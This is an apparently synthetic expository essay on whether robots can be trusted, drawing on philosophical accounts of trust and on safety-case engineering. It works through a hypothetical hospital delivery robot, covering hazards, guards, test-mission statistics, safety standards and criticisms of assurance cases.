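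In *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hannibal and Weiss (2022) give a more general version of the argument, without specifying which property robots lack. Its premises are that everything with the property is an appropriate target of trust between persons, that inanimate objects lack the property, and that robots are inanimate objects. To rule robots out, the argument also needs the premise that *only* things with the property are appropriate targets. That premise is easy to add, but someone who trusts a climbing rope would deny it.

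Philosophers also disagree about what the property is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes two objections to the view that it is goodwill. People seem to trust strangers without presuming that the strangers wish them well, and a con artist relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Commitment looks like a better candidate, but the robots that promised to do better after a failure were no more likely to succeed afterwards, so it is hard to see what the promise committed them to. A manufacturer's warranty is a real commitment, but it commits the manufacturer rather than the robot.

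Even some defenders of the argument leave room for exceptions. Jones, an early supporter of the goodwill view, wrote that people can trust only things with wills, but she counted firms and government bodies among these and allowed for artificial agents. On her view, people can trust a robot's manufacturer now and might be able to trust some future robot.

### The view from sociology

Wacquez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from sociology. They list four conditions for trust between people: both sides must be engaged in it, each must be able to betray the other, the person who trusts must defer to the other's judgement, and each must be able to make claims on the other. Robots meet none of these. It would be absurd, for example, for a person to tell a robot to treat them as they deserve. A sociologist could therefore accuse roboticists of a category error for classifying reliance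 on machines as trust.

Some of these conditions seem too strict. Baier accepts that people can trust someone who doesn't know about the trust or doesn't want it, so trust doesn't have to be mutual. The condition about judgement comes from Hertzberg, who held that someone who trusts a person can't also distrust them in some respects. But most philosophers think trust is usually limited to particular tasks. People can trust a neighbour to water their plants but not to look after their daughter.

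If Hertzberg is right, the well-calibrated trust that Lee and See recommend isn't trust, because the user keeps deciding which of the machine's functions deserve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond a certain point, the more closely people monitor someone, the less they trust them. Drivers have to monitor a partly automated car all the time, so the manufacturer should want them to rely on the car without trusting it in this sense.

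### Trusting a rope

*Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by Nguyen, gives the best reply to the argument from betrayal. Nguyen argues that people trust objects when they rely on them without asking whether they will work. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step. On firm ground, the same person walks while thinking about something else, and if the ground collapses, they feel something much stronger than disappointment.

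Nguyen argues that people use trust to make outside things part of their own agency. A climber whose trusted rope fails therefore feels betrayed in roughly the way people do when their memory fails or their hands shake. Nguyen doesn't claim that the rope has done anything morally wrong, and he presents this as one form of trust alongside the kind that depends on goodwill or commitment.

Much of Nguyen's evidence is about how people talk. He quotes a running manual that warns readers not to trust wooden bridges, and earthquake survivors who stopped trusting the ground. Critics could say these are figures of speech, and Nguyen admits that philosophers who study trust find "betrayed by the ground" a bizarre phrase. But the attitude exists, whatever we call it, and it matters for safety. The driver in the San Antonio crash understood his car's limits, but he may have stopped questioning whether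 it was driving safely.

Another objection is that people who trust an object are really trusting its maker. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope needs to know how it has been used since it left the factory, and can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. Similarly, someone relying on a robot arm with five years of wear on its brakes needs to know how the arm has been used.

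### Trust without trustworthiness

Social robots, which talk to people or behave like pets, are a harder case than ropes because they can seem to have goodwill. In *Should we Trust Social Robots?*, Massaguer Gómez (2025) argues that people can develop something resembling trust between persons towards a robot, even though it lacks the properties it would need to be either trustworthy or untrustworthy.

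Massaguer Gómez responds to two older approaches. Some philosophers start from the properties a thing must have before anyone can trust it. Others, such as Coeckelbergh, start from appearances and say that people trust robots that are good players of "the social game". Massaguer Gómez agrees that appearances explain why people come to trust robots, but denies that appearances make this trust appropriate.

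In Massaguer Gómez's argument, "trustworthy" has a moral meaning. The argument does not rule out a robot that is trustworthy in the engineer's sense, for example at lifting patients.

Massaguer Gómez concludes that people should not trust social robots for now, because doing so could cause harm and it may be unclear who is responsible for putting that harm right. This practical argument doesn't depend on whether robots can betray anyone, and it seems to apply to reliance as much as to trust. If a care robot drops a patient who relied on it without trusting it, it is no easier to say who should pay. Trust might still make such accidents more likely, if people who trust a robot check it less.

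Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, think it is pointless to tell people not to trust robots, because people naturally attribute human qualities to things they interact with often and so come to trust them. They would rather ask how much trust is suitable and for what purpose. They recommend finding the minimum that lets people use a robot effectively while limiting side effects such as manipulation. They also want designers to focus on trustworthiness, which designers can build and measure.

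Carli and Najjar's claim that trust can't be removed doesn't hold for everyone, since many people in the emergency maze refused a robot guide before seeing it do anything. Their advice to keep trust to the minimum is also questionable. Suppose a robot succeeds at 95 percent of its jobs and its user succeeds at 80 percent by hand. Ignoring effort, the user will choose the robot if they think it succeeds 82 percent of the time. But once practice raises their own success rate to 85 percent, they will stop using a robot that is still much better than they are. They would keep using it if they knew its true success rate. The advice makes more sense for emotional attachment, since a delivery robot can do its job without anyone becoming fond of it.

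### The problem of the façade

Sweeney (2022) argues in *Trusting social robots* that trust in social robots needs its own account, because the behaviour that wins people's trust is a façade. Among people, friendliness is fairly good evidence of a cooperative attitude, and trust depends on this. A robot can imitate friendliness without having any such attitude, so if users took the imitation as evidence of one, their trust would rest on a mistake.

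Sweeney answers that users don't make this mistake. Her example is PARO, a robot seal that comforts elderly patients. An owner might call theirs Snowy and treat her as a friend, while knowing that Snowy is a fictional character and the seal is a manufactured product. The owner can switch between the fiction and the facts. Sweeney contrasts this with an example from Tallant's *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* (2019), in which a five-year-old's sister tricks him into thinking that his blackboard is communicating with him. The boy really believes the blackboard has agency, so his trust is misplaced.

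But PARO is mainly for people with dementia, some of whom may be closer to the boy than to Sweeney's ideal owner. Knowing the facts may not be enough for other people either. *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, by Malle, Fischer and colleagues, describes a study in which researchers showed children that a robot was only a mechanism. The children still treated it as socially as other children did.

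Sweeney's practical conclusion holds despite this objection. The owner's trust in Snowy should depend on a separate judgement of the product, because a software update could change what the seal does without making her any less charming. An owner who read that the seals were recording private conversations for a marketing company would have good reason to stop trusting Snowy, even though she behaved exactly as before.

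Sweeney would call a robot seal unreliable if it recorded conversations, since that is outside its advertised purpose. But this stretches the meaning of "unreliable", because the seal might comfort its owner every time and record every conversation without a fault. The problem is closer to dishonesty, which a success rate wouldn't reveal.

### Expectations beyond performance

The recording seal is easier to describe using Malle and colleagues' account of trust as a set of expectations that someone or something will be reliable, competent, sincere or ethical. The seal is reliable and competent, but its owner also expected it to keep secrets.

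Separating these expectations helps show where social cues mislead people. When a person can do something difficult, others reasonably assume that the person can also do the simpler things it normally depends on. A robot may lack those simpler abilities. It might be able to tutor a child but unable to notice that the child is choking. Malle and colleagues also cite research in which people inferred from features such as arms and fingers that a robot could perceive and act, and from eyelashes, skin and clothing that it had feelings and a sense of right and wrong.

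Some of their examples are dated. One is a robot that asks "how are you?" but can't answer the same question, which a robot running on a modern language model can do. Better conversation could make the problem worse, though, because it gives people more reason to assume the robot has abilities it may still lack.

Hannibal and Weiss also object to treating trust as a matter of performance alone, because people also respond to robots socially and morally. They cite an experiment by Kaniarasu and Steinfeld in which people found a robot less trustworthy when it blamed itself for problems during a navigation task. Expectations about performance could partly explain this result, since a robot's admission of error is evidence that it performed badly. But it is harder for them to explain why people hold robots responsible for bad outcomes at all.

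Hannibal and Weiss propose getting around the argument about properties by studying the event of trust and asking whether what happens between a person and a robot is the same kind of event as trust between people. They illustrate the preconditions for trust with *Rest Energy*, a 1980 performance in which the artists Marina Abramović and Ulay held a drawn bow between them for about four minutes, with the arrow pointing at her heart. Harm was possible, she couldn't be sure it wouldn't happen, and she was exposed to it.

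These preconditions are a good test of whether an experiment puts anything at stake, but they can't distinguish trust from reliance. If a metal clamp had held the bowstring instead of Ulay, Abramović would have faced the same risk, uncertainty and exposure, but few people would say she trusted the clamp in the same way. The difference seems to come from something about Ulay, which brings back the question about properties that Hannibal and Weiss hoped to avoid.

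### Confidence without goodwill

People often rely on things they don't trust. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of online services whose privacy policies let them sell people's data. Users know this and sign up anyway, because the services are too useful to resist. A nurse whose hospital has bought a delivery robot may have even less choice about using it. So the slogan "no trust, no use", which researchers often give as a reason for studying trust, is false as a general rule.

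Devitt divides trust into competence and integrity, and suggests that integrity may matter more in the people who build and sell a system than in the system itself. A user's confidence could then depend on whether the robot operates reliably and its manufacturer is honest, without requiring the robot to be honest.

Social psychologists call some of this confidence assurance. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) distinguishes it from trust. Trust is a bias toward expecting goodwill from a partner one knows too little about, while assurance is seeing that the partner has an incentive to cooperate. The paper suggests that people in committed relationships have assurance, and that trust helps them leave when they could do better with someone new.

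Baier had described a similar case. After someone poisons food in a shop, customers may stop trusting each other but still count on other people's fear of the security guards to deter them from doing the same.

Incentives can't work directly on a robot, because it feels no fear, but they do work on its manufacturer and operator. Constraints, such as a device that limits its speed, act on the robot itself. If assurance includes constraints, it covers much, but not all, of people's confidence in robots.

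| Basis for confidence | In a person | In a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | A friend wants to keep a secret | None in the arm, though its designers may care about workers |
| Incentives | A shopkeeper protects the food to protect profits | The manufacturer wants to avoid a recall |
| Constraints | A bank clerk can't open the vault alone | A limiter slows the arm near people |
| Regularity | Kant keeps the same hours every day | The arm has put 99 percent of items in the right place |

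Confidence based on regularity is neither trust nor assurance in Yamagishi and Yamagishi's sense. Kant's neighbours could rely on his punctuality without knowing the reason for it. Such confidence is also easily misplaced when conditions change, as it was for the Patriot crews. Incentives can fail too. Uber had strong reasons to avoid killing anyone in Tempe, but it still reduced the size of its test crews.

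Confidence in a robot fits Yamagishi and Yamagishi's concept of assurance better than Baier's concept of trust. But assurance in their sense is still a belief held by the user, and it can be wrong. A worker may feel safe because a robot has a speed limiter, not knowing that somebody disconnected it last month. When engineers propose to talk about assurance instead of trust, they mean evidence that the limiter works.

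### Words, feelings and design

The argument from betrayal is a sound but limited point about how the word "trust" is used. The definition that roboticists took from Lee and See doesn't mention goodwill. Faulkner, another philosopher, accepts both uses of the word. He calls it predictive trust when we expect someone to do something, and affective trust when we also believe that they *ought* to do it. He thinks only affective trust can be betrayed, though predictive trust can be disappointed. Most research on trust in robots is about predictive trust, which is a coherent thing to study.

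Confusion arises when researchers assume that findings about one kind of trust apply to the other. A friend's apology can restore trust because it shows a change in attitude. A robot has no attitude to change, so its apology should restore confidence only if its performance has also changed.

The argument can't establish what users feel. Sweeney quotes older people who had lived with a rabbit-shaped robot. One had apologetically told it that a visiting son must have priority. Another said, "I only trusted it [the robot] when it believed me." These remarks suggest a social relationship, though people also talk to things they have no such relationship with, such as their cars. The guessing game in which a robot turned against its players, and lost only their moral trust, comes closer to a test of betrayal, but the study was very small. Designers have to deal with such feelings even if a philosopher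 considers them inappropriate.

The argument matters most as advice to designers, who shouldn't make a robot look as though it has goodwill if it has none. Masotti's *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* argues that people misjudge artificial agents because emotional displays are a reliable sign of trustworthiness in humans. Malle and colleagues recommend what the designer Dieter Rams called honest design, in which a product doesn't appear more capable than it is.

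Following this advice could make robots less comforting. Sweeney cites research in which robot dogs reduced loneliness about as much as living dogs did. If that comfort depends on a pretence of affection, removing the pretence would take it away from people who may have little other company. It seems more reasonable to allow the pretence where the user can enjoy it safely, and to be strict about cues that suggest the robot is looking after someone. For example, a robot seal could seem fond of its owner, but it shouldn't seem to be watching for falls if it can't detect them.

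The distinction also affects what a manufacturer can offer as evidence of safety. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), which is about AI systems in general, points out that a safety argument can't rely both on preventing a system from being an agent and on the system's honesty. The paper allows that a different philosophical account might extend honesty to systems without agency. Without such an account, a manufacturer who says that a robot is only a machine can't ask people to take the robot's reports on trust, and has to show how often they are accurate.

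## How assurance builds justified confidence

A manufacturer can use an assurance case to set out the evidence that its robot is fit for a stated use. The aim is justified confidence, meaning confidence no stronger than the evidence supports. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire in 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988. Safety cases have since spread to railways, cars, aircraft and medical devices.

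### A case for a hospital delivery robot

Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to six wards. The engineers begin with the claim they hope to establish, that the robot is adequately safe for routine deliveries. Hawkins starts the same way with an insulin pump, then defines each term in the claim. For the robot, the engineers would name the model and software version, list the corridors and lifts it may use, and say what counts as "adequately safe". Without these limits, someone could later use the case to justify sending the robot through the emergency department.

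Next, the engineers need a list of hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes one established method, which is to ask what would happen if each of the system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. A late delivery could delay a dose of antibiotics, and a wrong one could give a patient somebody else's drug. If a command to stop were missing, the robot could injure someone in the corridor. The engineers turn each hazard into a sub-claim and record any doubts beside the evidence.

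| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't injure people in corridors | Stopping tests with a full load | Wet floors could lengthen the stopping distance |
| It doesn't block emergency routes | Records of a trial on the wards | The battery could fail in front of a fire door |
| It brings the right medicine to the right ward | Thousands of test deliveries | Two wards have similar names |
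| Staff use it correctly | Observation of staff, including deliveries with planted errors | Agency nurses may never have seen the robot |

The argument is the reasoning for why these four sub-claims together establish the main claim. It works only if the list of hazards is complete, which *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats as a separate claim that needs its own support. The list here omits the risk that the robot carries an infection from one ward to another, so all four sub-claims could be true and the main claim false.

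Engineers also have to explain what their evidence means. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Suppose the robot stopped within 60 centimetres in all 200 tests. The hospital needs to know whether it will stop before it hits a patient who steps out of a doorway. To infer that from the test results, the engineers must show that the tests used realistic floors, loads and speeds, and that the robot would detect the patient in time.

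Evidence about how well a robot works can mislead if it leaves out the failures. In the Second World War, American planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, so the higher figure for the fuselage was not a good reason to put armour there. A hospital that judges its robot by the number of complaints could make a similar mistake, because nurses who have stopped using the robot have little reason to complain about it.

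### Evidence that staff will use the robot correctly

For the hospital, correct use might mean that pharmacists load the right drawer, nurses check the label before giving a medicine, and nobody disables the emergency stop to save time. Hawkins recommends keeping claims about operation in a separate argument, linked to the design argument, so that the people who run a system can find the parts that concern them.

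A training record shows only that staff attended, and a questionnaire about trust doesn't show what nurses do when a robot's delivery is wrong. The hospital could test this by sending dummy packages with the wrong patient's name and counting how many the nurses catch. To claim with 95 percent confidence that nurses catch at least 95 percent of such errors, the hospital would need them to catch 59 planted errors in a row, because nurses who catch exactly 95 percent have just under a 5 percent chance of doing so. To claim with the same confidence that they catch at least 99 percent, it would need 299 in a row.

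The hospital should spread these tests across wards, shifts and agency staff, since 59 catches by one careful nurse would be little evidence about anyone else. It should also leave long gaps between tests. People are worse at spotting problems that are rare, so a nurse who sees a planted error every day will probably be more alert than one who sees a real error once a year. Some tests should come months after the robot arrives, when a long run of correct deliveries may have made checking seem pointless.

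Correct use also includes relying on the robot when it works, so the hospital should count how often nurses reject a correct delivery, or walk to the pharmacy themselves and leave the ward short of staff.

### When a case is good enough

Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard, which they call indefeasibility. Developers must look for doubts and deal with them thoroughly enough to be confident that any that remain wouldn't change the decision.

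Suppose a nurse points out that the robot's scanner sweeps the corridor at ankle height and might miss an arm hanging from a trolley. The engineers add this doubt to the assurance case and test it with a dummy. If the robot hits the arm, they must change the robot or narrow the claim. If the robot stops in time, they keep the doubt and the test result on file so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again. They can also accept a doubt they can't settle, but only after showing that the risk is small. They still need to count these small risks, because ten together may be tolerable when 100 would not be.

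This standard gives developers a rule for when to stop, but applying it takes judgement. Nobody can record a doubt they haven't thought of, so the result depends on who reviews the case and how hard they look for flaws in it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which is about AI systems rather than robots, warns that small doubts add up in a large argument. If a case depends on 20 pieces of evidence and the engineers score their confidence in each at 99 percent, multiplying the scores gives only 82 percent confidence in the main claim.

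But with multiplication, deleting a piece of evidence raises the score, which is absurd. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed this calculation for comparing arguments, and in August 2025 they stopped recommending it for general use. Graydon and Holloway had already examined 12 other methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found that every one could give implausible results. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) and found a gap between the published methods and what practitioners need. For now, a hospital should be wary of a supplier who says its safety case is "97 percent certain".

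### Learned components and guards

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard also requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works. This is a problem for a robot that recognises people with a neural network, because engineers train the network on examples and can't fully explain its behaviour.

In their report on AI, which they revised in 2025, they describe two ways to respond. Engineers can try to show that the learned component is itself good enough to rely on, through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. Or engineers can assume that the component will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that they do understand. This is the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, though they see a spectrum between the two. (The labels are a little confusing, since a well-guarded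 robot can also deserve to be relied on.)

In the hospital, a neural network could steer the robot around beds and visitors while a separate, conventional program compares the robot's position with a map. If the robot left its permitted corridors, the program would cut power to the motors. Bloomfield and Rushby say that many robots could have a "virtual cage" of this kind. The engineers can make a strong argument that the cage works without knowing how the neural network works.

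A guard against hitting people is harder to build. A simple scanner could stop the robot whenever anything came within 60 centimetres, without having to tell a patient from a laundry cart. In a busy corridor, though, the robot would stop constantly, and staff might switch the guard off. A guard that used a neural network to recognise people would stop less often, but the engineers would have to justify relying on that network.

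The Tempe crash shows both sides of this problem. Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking that could have acted as a separate guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers, with a learned safety system dealing with most problems early and gently so that a cruder guard rarely has to act.

Adding a second neural network to detect people helps less than it would if the two networks' misses were unrelated, because some situations, such as a patient lying on the floor under a blanket, are hard for any network. If each network misses a person once in 1,000 encounters and the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the cases that defeat one network also defeat the other, both will miss once in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no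 feasible way to prove that two systems fail independently, although engineers can look for signs that they don't.

A human supervisor can also act as a guard, but the engineers would then need evidence of how well the supervisor catches the robot's mistakes.

### How many test missions are enough

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 fails. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the robot would complete *n* missions without a failure with probability 0.999 to the power *n*. The hospital needs this probability to be no more than 5 percent:

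0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

After 2,995 missions without a failure, the hospital can make its claim with 95 percent confidence. This means that a robot that misses the target would pass such a test at most 5 percent of the time, not that the claim has a 95 percent chance of being true.

If the hospital wants to allow one failure, the chance of having no failures or exactly one must be at most 5 percent:

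0.999^*n* + *n* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05.

This takes about 4,740 missions. The last column of the table shows how a robot twice as good as the target would do.

| Failures allowed | Missions needed | Chance that a robot failing once in 2,000 missions passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |

The test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects this good robot 78 percent of the time. The hospital also has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 missions and extends the test to 4,740 only after seeing a failure, a robot that fails once in 1,000 missions gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

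A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for late deliveries but not for injuries. At 40 missions a day, that rate would mean a failure every 25 days on average. To claim a rate below 1 in a million by testing alone, the hospital would need about 3 million missions without a failure, which would take one robot 205 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how the aircraft industry justifies confidence that testing alone cannot provide. A critical failure in an airliner must happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take around 115,000 years. If engineers know nothing else about a system, one that has run for *n* hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for another *n*. But if they already have good reason to be 95 percent confident that it contains no critical faults, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without a failure.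 They can then test enough to cover the first year of service and use that year's record to support the next.

This method depends on understanding the design well enough to justify the initial confidence. The hospital's engineers might understand a speed limiter that well, but they would struggle to understand a neural network to the same degree.

The hospital calculation also assumes that the missions are independent, that the conditions and software stay the same, and that someone can reliably tell when a mission has failed.

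**Independence** fails if one problem, such as a dirty scanner, can ruin a whole day's deliveries. At 40 missions a day, 2,995 missions cover only about 75 days. In the extreme case, where each day goes entirely well or entirely badly, 75 good days show only that fewer than about 4 percent of days go wrong.

**The same conditions** means the tests must match the robot's normal work. Night-time tests in empty corridors would poorly predict how the robot performs during visiting hours, much as the Patriot's tests poorly predicted how it would perform among many friendly aircraft.

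**Unchanged software** is the hardest assumption to meet. A robot that makes 40 deliveries a day completes about 1,200 in a month. If its manufacturer updates it every month, no version will complete the 2,995 missions the test requires. After 1,200 missions without a failure, the hospital could claim with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 1 mission in 400 fails. Its confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fails would be 70 percent. Ten robots could finish the test in about a week, but they would have to start again after the next update.

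Earlier test results are still useful if an update changes only the colour of the display. But engineers have to justify reusing them by looking at what changed, because the statistics can't show that they still apply. Guards make this easier to justify, because earlier tests of the guards remain relevant if the manufacturer updates only the navigation software. However, the new software might get the robot into situations those tests didn't cover.

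The hospital can also monitor events more common than accidents, such as how often the robot passes within 30 centimetres of a person. A sudden rise after an update would be a warning before anyone got hurt. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to adjust confidence in a safety argument while the system is running.

### What formal verification adds

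Tests cover only the situations that somebody tries, and no number of test missions could cover every possible sequence of inputs. With formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification in every case the specification covers. They might prove that the robot's controller never commands a speed above half a metre per second while the scanner reports an obstacle within two metres.

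The proof doesn't show that the scanner will detect a patient, that the wheels will grip a wet floor, or that half a metre per second is slow enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who said that mathematics can't settle whether a specification "actually does something useful". Rushby (2016), in *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 2*, notes that the proof tool may also contain an error, and that the engineers may have made false assumptions about the environment or modelled only part of the problem. A proof is therefore evidence within an assurance case and can't replace the case itself.

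Formal verification is most useful for guards, because engineers can state exactly what a guard must do. Neural networks are harder to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in their 2025 revision that researchers could guarantee that a tiny change in an image won't change a network's answer, but only if the network is fairly simple. Better tools may extend this guarantee to larger networks, but it wouldn't show that the answer was right. To prove that a network recognises patients, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of what a patient looks like to a camera.

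### Robot safety standards in 2026

Standards save engineers from working out every argument themselves. If a robot meets a suitable standard, its manufacturer can cite that as evidence in the assurance case. The table lists the main standards for industrial, personal-care and humanoid robots.

| Robots | Standard | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Safe robots and safe installation, with explicit requirements for safety functions | In force |
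| Industrial mobile robots in the US | ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026 | Safe day-to-day operation by the companies that use them | Published in 2026 |
| Personal-care robots | ISO 13482:2014 | Safe design, protective measures and information for users | In force, with a replacement in final draft |
| Self-balancing industrial robots, including two-legged ones | ISO 25785-1 | Protection against significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Committee draft |
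| Humanoids in China | Six national standards, including GB/T 48317.2-2026 | Technical requirements, including for how robots perceive their surroundings | Approved in 2026 |

The current version of ISO 10218 is its first major revision since 2011. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* explains that the revision spells out requirements for functional safety that the old version only implied. Functional safety means that the protective parts of a control system, such as an emergency stop, work when needed. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes the new American standard for companies that use mobile robots. The standard covers manufacturing, but a hospital could borrow from it when writing rules for its staff.

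*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, ISO's replacement for ISO 13482, has a wider scope. It covers personal and commercial uses and deals with physical contact between robots and people, but it isn't intended for medical applications. The hospital's robot probably counts as a service robot, though someone would have to decide whether carrying medicine is a medical application.

Existing safety standards leave a gap for two-legged robots. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is intended to fill this gap, but only for workplaces that restrict public access.

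Cutting the power makes many machines safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and could fall on someone without it. A virtual cage that works for a wheeled delivery robot would therefore need a different way to stop a humanoid.

China is moving faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the government recently approved six standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan for at least 100 by 2028, in areas including testing and safety governance.

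In Europe, a new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. But according to a guide described in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), ISO had published none of five planned documents on humanoid and legged robots. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology. Until they catch up, manufacturers of humanoids will have to build more of the safety argument themselves.

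### Criticisms of assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and the best-known critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

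Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for doubts and record what they find. Hawkins has them challenge each step of the argument before starting the next, then send the case to independent reviewers. These precautions are sensible, but developers still have an incentive to pass. A manufacturer that has to record doubts about its own robot can choose easy ones. The nurse who worries about an arm hanging from a trolley has less to lose by asking an awkward question, so reviewers like her may matter more than the method.

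Ladkin (2014) asked on a mailing list for safety engineers why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't also badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. Other ways of approving a system do also depend on human judgement, but his argument would be a stronger defence of safety cases if anyone had shown that those engineers are free of the bias.

Another criticism is that safety cases turn into paperwork. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *DesCert* (2022) explains that the manufacturer, BAE, had prepared a safety case for it between 2001 and 2004. The case distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could ignite it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *risk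 management in the oil and gas industry* cites his review as evidence that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

But Haddon-Cave also concluded that the Nimrod would not have been lost if BAE had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care. Hawkins says engineers should start the case while they can still change the design, and keep the argument about hazards separate from supporting material such as staff qualifications. Both practices would make it harder to bury a serious danger in a long document.

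This defence is reasonable for the Nimrod, but if supporters call every case that fails a bad one, no accident can ever count against the method. A fairer test would be whether ordinary engineers, with ordinary budgets and deadlines, usually produce good cases.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety enough to justify their cost. The admission is notable because all three work at the University of York, where much of the early research on safety cases took place. The most relevant study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) points to one reason for the lack of data: industries tend to use safety cases where accidents are severe but rare.

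Habli and colleagues reply that most other safety activities are just as poorly tested. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, such as detailed rules that every manufacturer must follow. That is the right comparison, because money spent on a safety case would probably otherwise go to other safety work. For delivery robots, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same design with hidden flaws, give one group a safety case and the other a checklist, and see which group finds more flaws.

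## Whether assurance should replace trust

A hospital may approve a delivery robot because of its safety case, but the nurses who work with it will probably never read that document. They will judge the robot by how it looks, what colleagues say about it and what it does on the ward. Whether engineers can aim for assurance instead of trust depends largely on how much those judgments matter.

### Tate's argument

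In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) argues for giving up trust as a goal. He wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, when executives and officials were calling for "built-in trust" in autonomous machines.

Tate first asks whose trust is meant. He quotes a policy paper that calls for military testing to build trust with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who gives it tasks. Tate thinks the two need different things. The commander decides whether to use the system at all, and needs strong evidence that it is fit for the mission. The operator decides from task to task whether to rely on it, which also depends on training, practice and the design of the controls. Congress needs a reason to pay for the system, and the public needs to believe that it serves national security within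 ethical limits.

Assurance that persuades one audience may mean nothing to another. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators, though it might have reassured passengers.

Tate then argues that nobody can build trust into a machine. A watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch, but trust is in people's minds and changes with what they see and hear. Design influences trust, but he says designers have no method that reliably produces the right amount. They have to find it by trial and error with the people who will use the machine.

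Tate wants engineers to replace general calls for trust with specific claims. For each claim, they should name the audience, the evidence that would support it and how confident the audience needs to be. In the hospital, "staff must trust the robot" might become "the safety manager needs to be 95 percent confident that nurses catch at least 95 percent of wrong deliveries". Testers would then know what to measure, and the manager could tell whether the robot had failed the test.

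Tate calls a system assured when the authorities in charge have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to allow its use in stated contexts. He defines a trustworthy system by three conditions.

- When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
- When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable.
- The people who are meant to work with it dependably use it correctly.

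The condition about correct use rules out a self-driving car that bores its operator for hours and then needs sudden, decisive action, however well the car drives the rest of the time. Tate also cites software for reading medical scans, which helped doctors find cancers in experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary practice.

By this definition, a machine can become less trustworthy without changing. Suppose the hospital robot brings the wrong medicine once in 1,000 deliveries, and nurses catch 95 percent of these errors. A wrong medicine then gets past them once in 20,000 deliveries. If a long run of correct deliveries makes the nurses careless and they catch only 60 percent, a wrong medicine gets past them once in 2,500 deliveries, which is eight times as often.

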